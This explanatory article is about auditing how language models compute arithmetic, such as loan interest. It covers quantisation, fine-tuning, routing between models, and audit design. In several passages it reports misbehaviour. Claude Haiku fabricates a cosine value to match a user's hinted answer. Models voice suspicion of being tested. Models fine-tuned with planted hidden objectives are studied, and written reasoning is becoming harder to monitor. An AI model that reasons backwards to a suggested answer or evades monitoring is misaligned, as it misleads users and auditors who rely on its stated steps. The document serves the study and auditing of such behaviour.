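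When the model has a calculator or can run a short program, it writes an expression such as 48250*0.048*90/360, and the tool returns 579. How the model itself multiplies is then irrelevant, because the tool does the multiplication. The model can still write the wrong expression or misuse the result. If it uses the original loan amount, the tool returns 600, and if it assumes a 365-day year, the tool returns 571.07. Both results are correct for the expressions the tool was given. The model could also receive 579 and write 597. An auditor with a log of the call can find this copying error by comparing the tool's output with the model's answer, but has to read the contract to find the other two errors.

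Tool use can also fail because of faults in the software around the model, which a graph of the model would not reveal. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, on the blog thezvi, quotes Anthropic's account of a trial in which teams used Claude Mythos 5.2 on demanding biology tasks. The teams reported significant operational problems, which Anthropic links to particular product interfaces and tool use, and not necessarily to the model's ability.

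### When the written steps are not the computation

Haiku's description of how it added 36 and 59 came after the answer. Steps written before the answer could be more reliable, because the model can use them. Lindsey and colleagues examined three cases in which Haiku wrote out a short calculation.

In one example, the problem was to multiply the square root of 0.64 by 5 and round down. Haiku wrote that the root is 0.8, and the graph showed that it had actually computed this, using features for square roots to get the 8 from the 64 in the problem.

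Another problem replaced the square root with the cosine of 23,423, which is hard to work out without a calculator. Haiku still wrote a value, but the graph contained no sign of a calculation that could have produced it, so the model appears to have guessed. This is weaker evidence than finding a path would be, because error nodes may hide some of the computation.

The third case used the same cosine, but the user added that they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine is 0.8 and that 5 × 0.8 gives the answer, 4. In the graph, the 0.8 traced back to the user's 4 and to the 5 that the model was about to multiply by. Haiku had worked backwards, choosing the value that would lead to the suggested answer. The actual cosine is about 0.755 if the angle is in radians and 0.921 if it is in degrees.

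The text in the first and third cases looks much the same, and both contain the step "0.8". The graphs differ in where the 0.8 comes from. In the third case, an auditor could also have found the error by calculating the cosine.

A hint could do more damage on the loan statement. If the customer writes "I make it $600", the model might select the original loan of $50,000 instead of the outstanding balance because it leads to 600. Every written step would then be arithmetically correct, so checking the steps with a calculator would not reveal the error. An auditor could detect this without a graph by removing or changing the hint and rerunning the request. If the model switches to the outstanding balance, the hint influenced its choice of operand, and a graph would mainly help show how.

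These are three hand-picked examples from one model, so they show that each kind of behaviour occurs but not how often. Lindsey and colleagues describe their case studies as a biased sample, shaped by what their tools can detect.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper from Anthropic, suggests that written reasoning can only ever cover part of what a model does. According to the summary in RSS Parrot's feed of Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Claude has a small set of representations that it can report on and reason with, and a much larger volume of automatic processing beneath them. If the arithmetic is in the automatic part, asking the model for more detailed steps may produce a longer explanation without producing a more accurate one. This is a conjecture, since the summary does not mention arithmetic.

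### Weights with fewer bits

Researchers usually study a model with 16 or 32 bits per weight. To save memory and time, companies often serve a quantised version, with weights rounded to 8 or 4 bits. The simplest scheme rounds each weight in a group to the nearest whole multiple of a common step. If the largest weight in a group is 1.4, a signed 4-bit scheme uses a step of 1.4/7 = 0.2, and a weight of 0.27 becomes 0.2. With 8 bits, the step is 1.4/127, or about 0.011, and the same weight becomes about 0.265.

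*Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) tested whether interpretable features survive this rounding. Duan ran the original and rounded versions of Gemma-2-2B on the same 500,000 tokens and read both with the same sparse autoencoder at layer 12. A feature counted as surviving if its activations in the two versions had a correlation above 0.9. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

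| Bits per weight | Features that survive | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.1% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 81.3% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 51.3% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 27.7% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 12.4% | +46.1% |

The 7-bit model predicted text slightly better than the original, although nearly a fifth of the features had changed noticeably. A company that checked only perplexity would have seen no problem. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) makes a similar point about rounding activations instead of weights.

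The features that do not survive at 6 bits are degraded but not destroyed, with correlations between 0.5 and 0.9. Features with a low peak activation are the most vulnerable. At 6 bits, 5% of the quarter with the lowest peaks survived, compared with 92% of the quarter with the highest.

The survival figures could be too pessimistic or too optimistic for an auditor's purposes. The autoencoder measures each feature along the direction it had in the original model, so a feature that has shifted slightly counts as degraded even if later layers can still use it. But correlation ignores scale, so a feature whose activations all fell by half would still have a correlation of 1, even though its edges in an attribution graph would be half as strong. Duan also counted only features active on more than one token in a thousand, which may exclude features as specific as Haiku's _6 + _9.

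Singh and Sajjad (2025) report more reassuring results in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*. They compared models of up to 7 billion parameters at 16, 8 and 4 bits on tasks such as reading comprehension and detecting toxic comments. Accuracy usually fell by 1 to 4%, and the share of neurons that are almost never active hardly changed. They found no change drastic enough to count against quantisation, but there were exceptions, such as the 8-bit version of Phi-2, whose accuracy in classifying film reviews fell by 17%.

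They also counted the neurons that contribute most to the answer in three layers of each model. In Mistral-7B, the count fell from 1,487 at 16 bits to 1,113 at 4 bits, while in Phi-2 it rose from 966 to 1,104. Two versions of a model could each have 1,000 important neurons and share none of them, so an auditor would also need to know how many neurons the versions share.

One safeguard would be to keep a known circuit's components at higher precision. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Structure of Quantization Damage in LLMs*, tested several versions of this idea on nine open models with up to 8 billion parameters. They rounded each model to 4 bits, restored one layer at a time to 8 bits, and measured how much of the lost accuracy this recovered on 22 general tasks.

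In activation patching, the first and last MLPs appeared most important, but restoring the layers at those two ends recovered at most 13% of the loss in six of the nine models. On average, recovering 75% took about half of all layers. Hu and Ramachandran also measured how far each task's pattern of attention-head activity drifted after rounding. Tasks with more drift seemed to lose more accuracy (r = 0.377), but controlling for the model and the type of task reduced the correlation to 0.05.

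A component can therefore be central to the computation and still tolerate rounding well. Small errors spread over many layers may also change an answer without any one component failing. At 8 bits, losses were mostly within the noise of the test. At 4 bits, using a separate scale for every 128 weights instead of one per row recovered between 33% and 79% of the loss. Duan used the coarser scaling, so 4-bit versions with finer scales may preserve more features than the 12.4% in the table.

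None of these studies tests an arithmetic circuit before and after quantisation, and apparently no other published study does. Such a test would not be hard to run on Llama-3-8B. Researchers could take the 4-bit version, swap the outputs of the heads that carry the operands, and check whether the answer changes as it does in the original model. They could also redraw the operand plots of the important neurons and count how many still follow the same rule. They would need to check the precision of the circuit search itself, because some methods reduce it to save time. *PAHQ* (2025), for example, searches at mixed precision and keeps only the critical attention heads at high precision.

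### The same request, twice

A customer who sends the same request twice may get two different figures, partly because chatbots usually draw each token at random according to its probability. If the logit of 579 is 2 points above that of 578, and no other token is likely, the model writes 578 about 12% of the time. An attribution graph could explain why 578 had that much probability, but chance determines which replies contain it.

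The output can still vary even if the model always writes the most likely token. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the terms can affect a sum. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 is 100 if the computer adds from left to right, because it rounds 100.4 down to 100 each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which the hardware adds up the terms inside a layer. The resulting differences in the logits are tiny, but they can change which token the model writes if two tokens are nearly tied.

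An auditor who reruns a disputed request alone on a test machine may therefore get 579 when the customer got 578, and then explain the wrong answer. The gap between the top two logits indicates how serious this risk is. In Qwen3-4B, near-ties between digits should be most common where the carry potential is close to a whole number. In longer replies, one different token early in the reply can lead the model to write different steps.

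### Which model answered?

A product's name does not always identify the model that produced a reply. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 as one underlying model with different safeguards. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable blocks high-risk cybersecurity requests and most biology research tasks. When it does, Anthropic serves a reply from an older model, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity or Opus 5 for biology.

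This can affect ordinary calculations, such as the growth of a bacterial culture at a constant rate, which follows the same formula as compound interest. If Fable's filter blocks the question about the culture, Opus 5 does the calculation, and an explanation of how Fable multiplies would not apply. The filter also changes between versions. In early testing, Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, so some requests that once went to an older model now stay with Fable.

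A provider can also alter the model's internal computation for certain requests. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, its documentation described such a measure for prompts about building highly capable AI. The newsletter article *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic could make the model less effective by changing the prompt, applying steering vectors or using a lightly fine-tuned version, without telling the user. A steering vector is a fixed vector that the provider adds to the residual stream, so a graph of the unsteered model would omit one cause of the answer. The LessWrong post *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the System Card* reports that, after strong criticism, Anthropic replaced the measure within 48 hours with a visible switch to Opus 4.8. The original measure covered a narrow set of requests that would not have included a loan statement, but users it did affect could not have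 known that the usual model was not answering.

Even an official evaluation may cover a slightly different model from the one on sale. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, examined an early version of Mythos 5.2 before its release. According to thezvi, that version was stronger at AI research than the released one. The difference may not affect how the model calculates interest payments, but we can't infer that from the shared name.

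### What fine-tuning changes

Many companies also fine-tune a general model on their own documents. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tracked how circuits change during fine-tuning. They chose five kinds of mathematical problem that Pythia-1.4B initially did poorly on, including addition and subtraction with numbers up to 500. They fine-tuned the model on 80% of the problems. At each of several checkpoints, they used the other 20% to extract a circuit consisting of the 5% of edges with the highest scores. They measured the change between consecutive checkpoints by counting the nodes and edges that had entered or left the circuit and dividing by the number in the original circuit.

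In the three highlighted tasks, edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes. The same heads and MLPs mostly remained in the circuit, but the connections between them changed, especially in the middle layers. The early layers changed little. An auditor who compared only lists of components before and after fine-tuning could conclude that the old explanation still held, even if information now took a different route.

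Part of the contrast may come from how they built the circuits. Each head or MLP has many edges, so the top 5% of edges can touch most components both before and after training, leaving few nodes to add or remove. Some of the edge changes may also be noise of the kind that Méloux and colleagues measured, but noise alone would not explain why the changes shrank as fine-tuning went on.

Wang and colleagues also studied two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45, which resemble an interest calculation more closely than a single sum does. Combining the circuit for addition and subtraction with the one for multiplication and division gave a reasonable approximation of the circuit for these problems. If this holds in larger models, an auditor could reuse explanations of single operations, but would still need to find out how the first result reaches the second operation.

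Pythia-1.4B learned to solve problems it had mostly got wrong before. A deployed model that can already calculate interest might change much less when a company fine-tunes it on the company's loan contracts.

### Small models and short prompts

The quantisation and fine-tuning studies cover models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the most detailed graphs of addition come from the two-year-old Claude 3.5 Haiku. METR reported that a newer model, Mythos 5.2, solves a clear majority of a set of research tasks, each equivalent to about a month of unpublished academic work. Newer models might add in much the same way as Haiku, since addition is no harder than it was, but researchers would have to check.

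A model may also treat a prompt differently if it looks like a test. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model, which makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict, according to Help Net Security. This finding comes from safety testing, and such suspicion is unlikely to change the answer to a sum. It could more plausibly affect how carefully a model reads a document or whether it reports a doubtful figure.

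The length of real prompts is a more immediate obstacle. Haiku's transcoder has 235 active features per token, so a seven-token prompt produces around 1,600 feature nodes before pruning, and a 5,000-token loan statement would produce nearly 1.2 million. The number of possible edges would be about half a million times larger. An auditor could shorten the statement to the lines with the balance and the rate, but that would remove the other figures the model might have confused with them.

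## What an audit would have to include

In a hypothetical audit based on the loan statement, a bank uses a language model to read customers' statements and tell them how much interest is due. The right answer in the example is $579, based on the outstanding balance of $48,250. A model that used the original loan of $50,000 would answer $600. The bank hires an auditor to find out whether its model reliably uses the outstanding balance.

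### A claim that could turn out to be false

An audit would have to include a claim specific enough to test. An auditor could claim that, when the model answers directly, it uses the amount labelled "outstanding balance" and ignores the original loan amount, whereas "the model understands loan statements" is too vague. The claim also needs a domain, such as English statements for a single loan in the bank's current layout, with balances between $1,000 and $999,999.

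An audit also needs a rule for what counts as success. Suppose a second statement has the same terms but a balance of $50,250. If the auditor replaces the model's internal representation of the first balance with that of the second, the answer should change from $579 to $603. Any other answer counts as a failure, even if it is closer to $603 than $579 is.

The auditor should also write down rival explanations that fit ordinary statements equally well. Repayments make the balance smaller than the original loan, so a model that always picks the smaller amount, instead of identifying the balance, would nearly always be right. The two rules give different answers if unpaid charges push the balance above the original loan, to $51,200. The interest is then $614.40, but a model that picks the smaller amount would still output $600.

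No interpretability method can produce a claim like this, because it depends on which errors matter to the bank.

### What outside tests can settle, and what needs access

An auditor can test much of the claim from outside the model. If only the original loan changes, from $50,000 to $60,000, the answer should stay at $579. If only the balance changes, to $50,250, the answer should rise to $603. Statements with a balance above the original loan would expose a model that picks the smaller amount. These tests are easy to run, and a bank manager can understand the results without knowing how the model works internally.

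Each further level of access allows additional tests.

| Access | What the auditor can add |
|---|---|
| Answers only | Change one amount at a time and compare the answers |
| Token probabilities | See how close the model came to answering $600 |
| Weights and activations | Swap the representation of the balance, or trace what else influences the answer |
| Training data, code and staff | Find out whether fine-tuning taught the model to prefer one of the amounts |

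*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors also need the lower two rows. Access to weights and activations lets them attack and interpret the model more thoroughly, and information about its development helps them design better tests. For the loan model, the main benefit would be finding explanations that nobody had thought of. A trace might show that a figure from an unrelated table influences the answer, and the auditor could then confirm this from outside the model by changing the figure and checking whether the answer changes.

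The case for starting with outside tests is also strong. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post about the work of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, advises researchers to try the simplest methods first, such as prompting or reading the model's written reasoning, and to add complexity only when these fail. This advice is for research projects, but it also suits an audit. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) respond to the related view that practical results are enough in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, pointing out that someone still has to define a good result and check that the test cases resemble real use. That is true, but outside tests can meet both conditions.

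Outside tests may become less informative if models do more of their work without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This weakens checks that rely on reading the model's steps, but not tests that change an amount and look at the answer.

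A bank that runs an open-weight model on its own servers already has the weights and activations, but a bank that buys answers from a developer usually has to negotiate for them. The most extensive access so far has gone to groups that assess safety. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the evaluation, these groups can use model checkpoints, source code and training data, and talk to the researchers responsible. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. Goodfire will analyse model internals, and its main aims include monitoring and debugging training runs. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman pledged in September.

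Whatever access the auditor has, they have to inspect the same version of the model that answers the bank's customers, including any rounding of its weights. Interpretability methods cannot confirm that the versions match. The provider could record a version identifier with each reply, and the auditor could compare the token probabilities of the inspected copy with those of the live service on the same prompts. A close match would be good evidence that the same version answered those prompts, though the provider might still send other requests to a different model.

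### Real statements, divided by customer

The auditor should draw statements at random from the bank's actual requests and keep everything the model would see, including the customer's message. Lan and colleagues recommend random or complete samples because researchers can otherwise choose examples that favour their explanation.

A random sample may contain few of the most revealing cases. If one statement in 200 has a balance above the original loan, 400 random statements will include two on average, with a 13% chance of including none. The auditor should therefore sample these statements separately and weight the results by how common such statements are. Someone also has to use the contract to work out the correct interest for every statement, which no interpretability method can do.

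Next, the auditor divides the statements into a discovery set and a test set. The auditor can use the discovery set to look for the heads and features that carry the balance and to try different layers and intervention strengths. Before opening the test set, the auditor writes down the chosen components, layers, strengths and success rule. He et al. similarly recorded their claims about circuits before the first live intervention.

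All statements from one customer should go into the same set. Two monthly statements for the same loan may differ only in the balance and a date, so if they are in different sets, the test repeats an example the auditor has already studied. The random split in Hu and colleagues' experiment with GPT-2 hid failures in the same way.

### Controls for the loan model

Lan and colleagues list common mistakes in interpretability studies, with a check for each. Four of them apply directly to the loan audit.

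| Mistake | Check in the loan audit |
|---|---|
| The explanation fails on other data | Include balances above the original loan and statements with unusual charges |
| Researchers show only favourable examples | Report every failure in the random sample |
| The method would "explain" anything | Repeat the analysis on a copy of the model with shuffled weights |
| The evidence is only a correlation | Swap the representation of the balance and check for $603 |

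Existing methods can supply all four checks, though researchers have mostly applied them to much shorter prompts.

The auditor should also test which information the swap changes. The chosen heads might carry the entire line of the statement, or whichever amount comes second on the page, rather than the balance. The auditor could test the second possibility by reversing the order of the two amounts. As a control, the auditor could swap the same heads' outputs while the model answers an unrelated question, such as the date of the next payment, and check that the answer stays the same.

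Feature labels need a separate check because of absorption, in which a general feature stays inactive in cases that a more specific feature covers. A feature labelled "outstanding balance" might not activate on statements that use the phrase "amount still owed". Lan and colleagues recommend checking how many of the relevant cases activate the feature, and intervening to find out whether absorption explains why the others don't.

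### Comparing the model with others

The auditor may want to know whether the model picks amounts in an unusual way. Checking this currently usually requires training and labelling a new set of features for every model. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026) proposes training a shared set once on several reference models and reusing it.

For a given text, an encoder E combines the activations of four reference models, h₁ to h₄, into one list of feature activations, z. Each reference model has a decoder that reconstructs its own activations from z. To add a new model with activations h\*, researchers leave z unchanged and fit only a new decoder, D\*:

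z = E(h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄)

r = h\* − D\*z

The residual r is the part of the new model's activations that the shared features do not reconstruct. Wu and Che train a second, smaller dictionary on it to find how the new model differs.

This design limits what the shared features can show, because z comes entirely from the reference models. If the reference models all select the outstanding balance on a statement while the audited model selects the original loan, the shared features will still describe the balance. The discrepancy can appear only in the residual. Wu and Che therefore treat an active feature as evidence about the audited model only if something else, such as an intervention, supports it.

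They tested the method on versions of Mistral and Qwen with about 7 billion parameters, fine-tuning each model towards three odd objectives, such as promoting an invented dessert brand or defending Ptolemy's account of the planets. Then they ranked the residual features by how much more active they were on answers with the planted objective than on control answers. For Mistral, they compared the result with a sparse autoencoder trained on that model alone and with a crosscoder, a dictionary that covers two models.

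| Method | New training data per audited model | Average rank of the first matching feature |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 400 million tokens | 12 |
| Crosscoder | 400 million tokens | 9 |
| Reference atlas | 52,622 tokens and 360 transcripts | 1 |

The atlas also ranked the planted objective first in every run on Qwen. The table doesn't count the 150 million tokens used to train the atlas initially.

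The comparison may overstate the atlas's advantage. Its residual dictionary was trained on the transcripts, and in one example 59% of the token positions came from the prompts meant to elicit the objective. The other two methods were probably trained mostly on general text, since 360 transcripts are far too few to supply 400 million tokens. Training an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the same transcripts would show how much of the advantage comes from the atlas itself.

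The models also expressed these objectives in every answer to the relevant prompts, so an auditor could have noticed the dessert brand by reading a few replies. When Wu and Che suppressed the top six residual directions strongly enough, the share of answers expressing the objective fell from 100% to 0%. On the control prompts it was 0% both before and after, so this result does not show that the model's other abilities survived. Wu and Che acknowledge that the intervention can make answers generic.

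None of the tests involves arithmetic. An atlas could still be useful if the auditor suspected that the bank's fine-tuning had introduced a new behavior. It would be much less useful for finding a mistake that the reference models also make. If they all picked the smaller amount, for example, the shared features would include that behavior, and the residual would show nothing unusual.

### How many independent results?

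Suppose the swap produces the expected interest on 380 of 400 test statements, a success rate of 95% with a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. If the 400 statements come from 40 customers with ten each, and the model treats all of a customer's statements alike, the test has only 40 independent results and the margin is about 7 points.

In Wu and Che's study of political topics, suppressing a group of residual features in Qwen lowered its refusal rate on political prompts from 100% to 64%. They scored 1,000 answers, 50 to each of 20 prompts. The margin of error is about 3 points if all the answers are independent, and about 21 points if the answers to each prompt are all alike. The drop is probably real in either case, but its size is much less certain than it would be with 1,000 independent answers.

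The choice of components also adds uncertainty. The auditor can repeat the search on resampled statements from the discovery set, as Méloux and colleagues did, and report how often each head or feature reappears. A formal certificate may require hundreds to tens of thousands of interventions. No established method combines uncertainty about the prompts, the components and the feature labels into a single figure, so the report should give each separately.

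### A report that someone else can check

Wu and Che provide a template for reporting a finding. Applied to the loan model, its main entries could look like this.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model calculates interest from the labelled balance |
| Features | The features that carry the balance, with their activations on sample statements |
| Comparison | How strongly the same features appear in the reference models |
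| Behaviour | Answers when only one of the two amounts changes |
| Intervention | How often the swap gives the expected interest, and its effect on unrelated requests |
| Scope | Reference models, sample of statements, layer and open questions |

The auditor should add the exact model version, the error bars, the failed attempts and the formula behind every score.

Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about how a small network learns group operations, a class that includes modular addition. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their results could not be compared because their methods differed. Lan and colleagues therefore propose continuous reviewing, in which researchers keep adding replications, criticisms and negative results to a shared platform after a study is published. The platform's users would turn recurring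 lessons into revisable guidelines.

They also want each claim to list the evidence and assumptions it depends on, so that readers are warned if one fails. The loan finding might assume that the auditor inspected the right version, that the sample was representative, and that the features are labeled correctly. If each assumption has an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is only about 86%.

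The platform is still a proposal, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that it has no users yet. It depends on researchers checking each other's work, for which they currently get little credit. Lan and colleagues hope that public portfolios of reviews will change this. They also warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

Confidentiality is a more immediate problem for the bank, which cannot publish its customers' statements. METR had a similar problem after it studied how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. According to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German repost of the report, METR could publish its overall conclusions on risk freely, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement more than METR considers ideal. Apollo's agreement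 lets OpenAI ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how the removal affects its conclusions.

The bank could publish the code and a set of invented statements, and let a second auditor repeat the analysis on the real ones under a confidentiality agreement.

### When to repeat the audit

The report should state in advance which changes would require a new audit:

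- a new model version, further fine-tuning or different rounding of the weights
- a new system prompt, calculator tool or statement layout
- a clear rise in unusual statements, such as those with a balance above the original loan
- new evidence that one of the methods used in the audit is unreliable

The auditor can keep a fixed set of statements and rerun the outside tests after either of the first two kinds of change. For a new model version, the auditor should also repeat the swaps, even if every answer stays the same. It is unclear how large an internal change has to be before the old explanation stops being useful. Research on quantisation and fine-tuning has measured changes in features and circuits, but not this threshold.

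Some banks are interested in continuous monitoring. In an October 2026 Risk.net podcast, *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026), Shater and Tatsat of Barclays discussed their method for monitoring AI with mechanistic interpretability. A simple monitor for the loan model would record how strongly the balance and the original loan each influence the answer, and send the statement to a person when the original loan has more influence. The bank would have to show that the monitor finds errors that the outside tests miss.

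### What the law asks for

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, will require providers of systems it classifies as high-risk to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and declare it in the instructions for use. They will also have to document the system's general logic and main design choices. If documents and tests cannot settle whether a system complies, authorities can request its source code. None of these provisions requires a circuit or an attribution graph, and a provider could support its accuracy figure with ordinary test results. The high-risk category includes systems that assess a person's creditworthiness, but a tool that only calculates interest on an existing loan would probably fall outside it.

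Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a stricter law for developers of the most capable models. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the law would require risk assessments, independent testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators with access similar to that of employees. That access would make mechanistic audits easier, but the proposal as reported does not require a mechanistic explanation.

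### Where the laboratories are heading

The developers best placed to explain their models in full are giving that goal less priority. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on breaking models into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the past year, the team has moved towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now focuses on detecting misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words and finding the causes of unwanted actions, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

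Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes a similar change by Google DeepMind's team, from ambitious reverse-engineering to tasks on current models with measurable results. Cammarata's claim that most neurons have one main meaning would support the more ambitious approach, but Hindustan Times notes that it is too early to tell whether his approach will work on the millions of neurons in the largest models.

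An auditor should therefore not expect developers to fully explain how their models multiply. The developers' new priorities may still help with individual errors. If the bank's model tells a customer to pay $600, the auditor needs to find out what led it to use the original loan. Lindsey describes similar investigations, which often depend on what drove a model's decision. But those investigations concern behaviour such as cyberattacks and attempts to hide forbidden actions, where the developer already knows that something went wrong, whereas a customer may never report a plausible but wrong interest figure.
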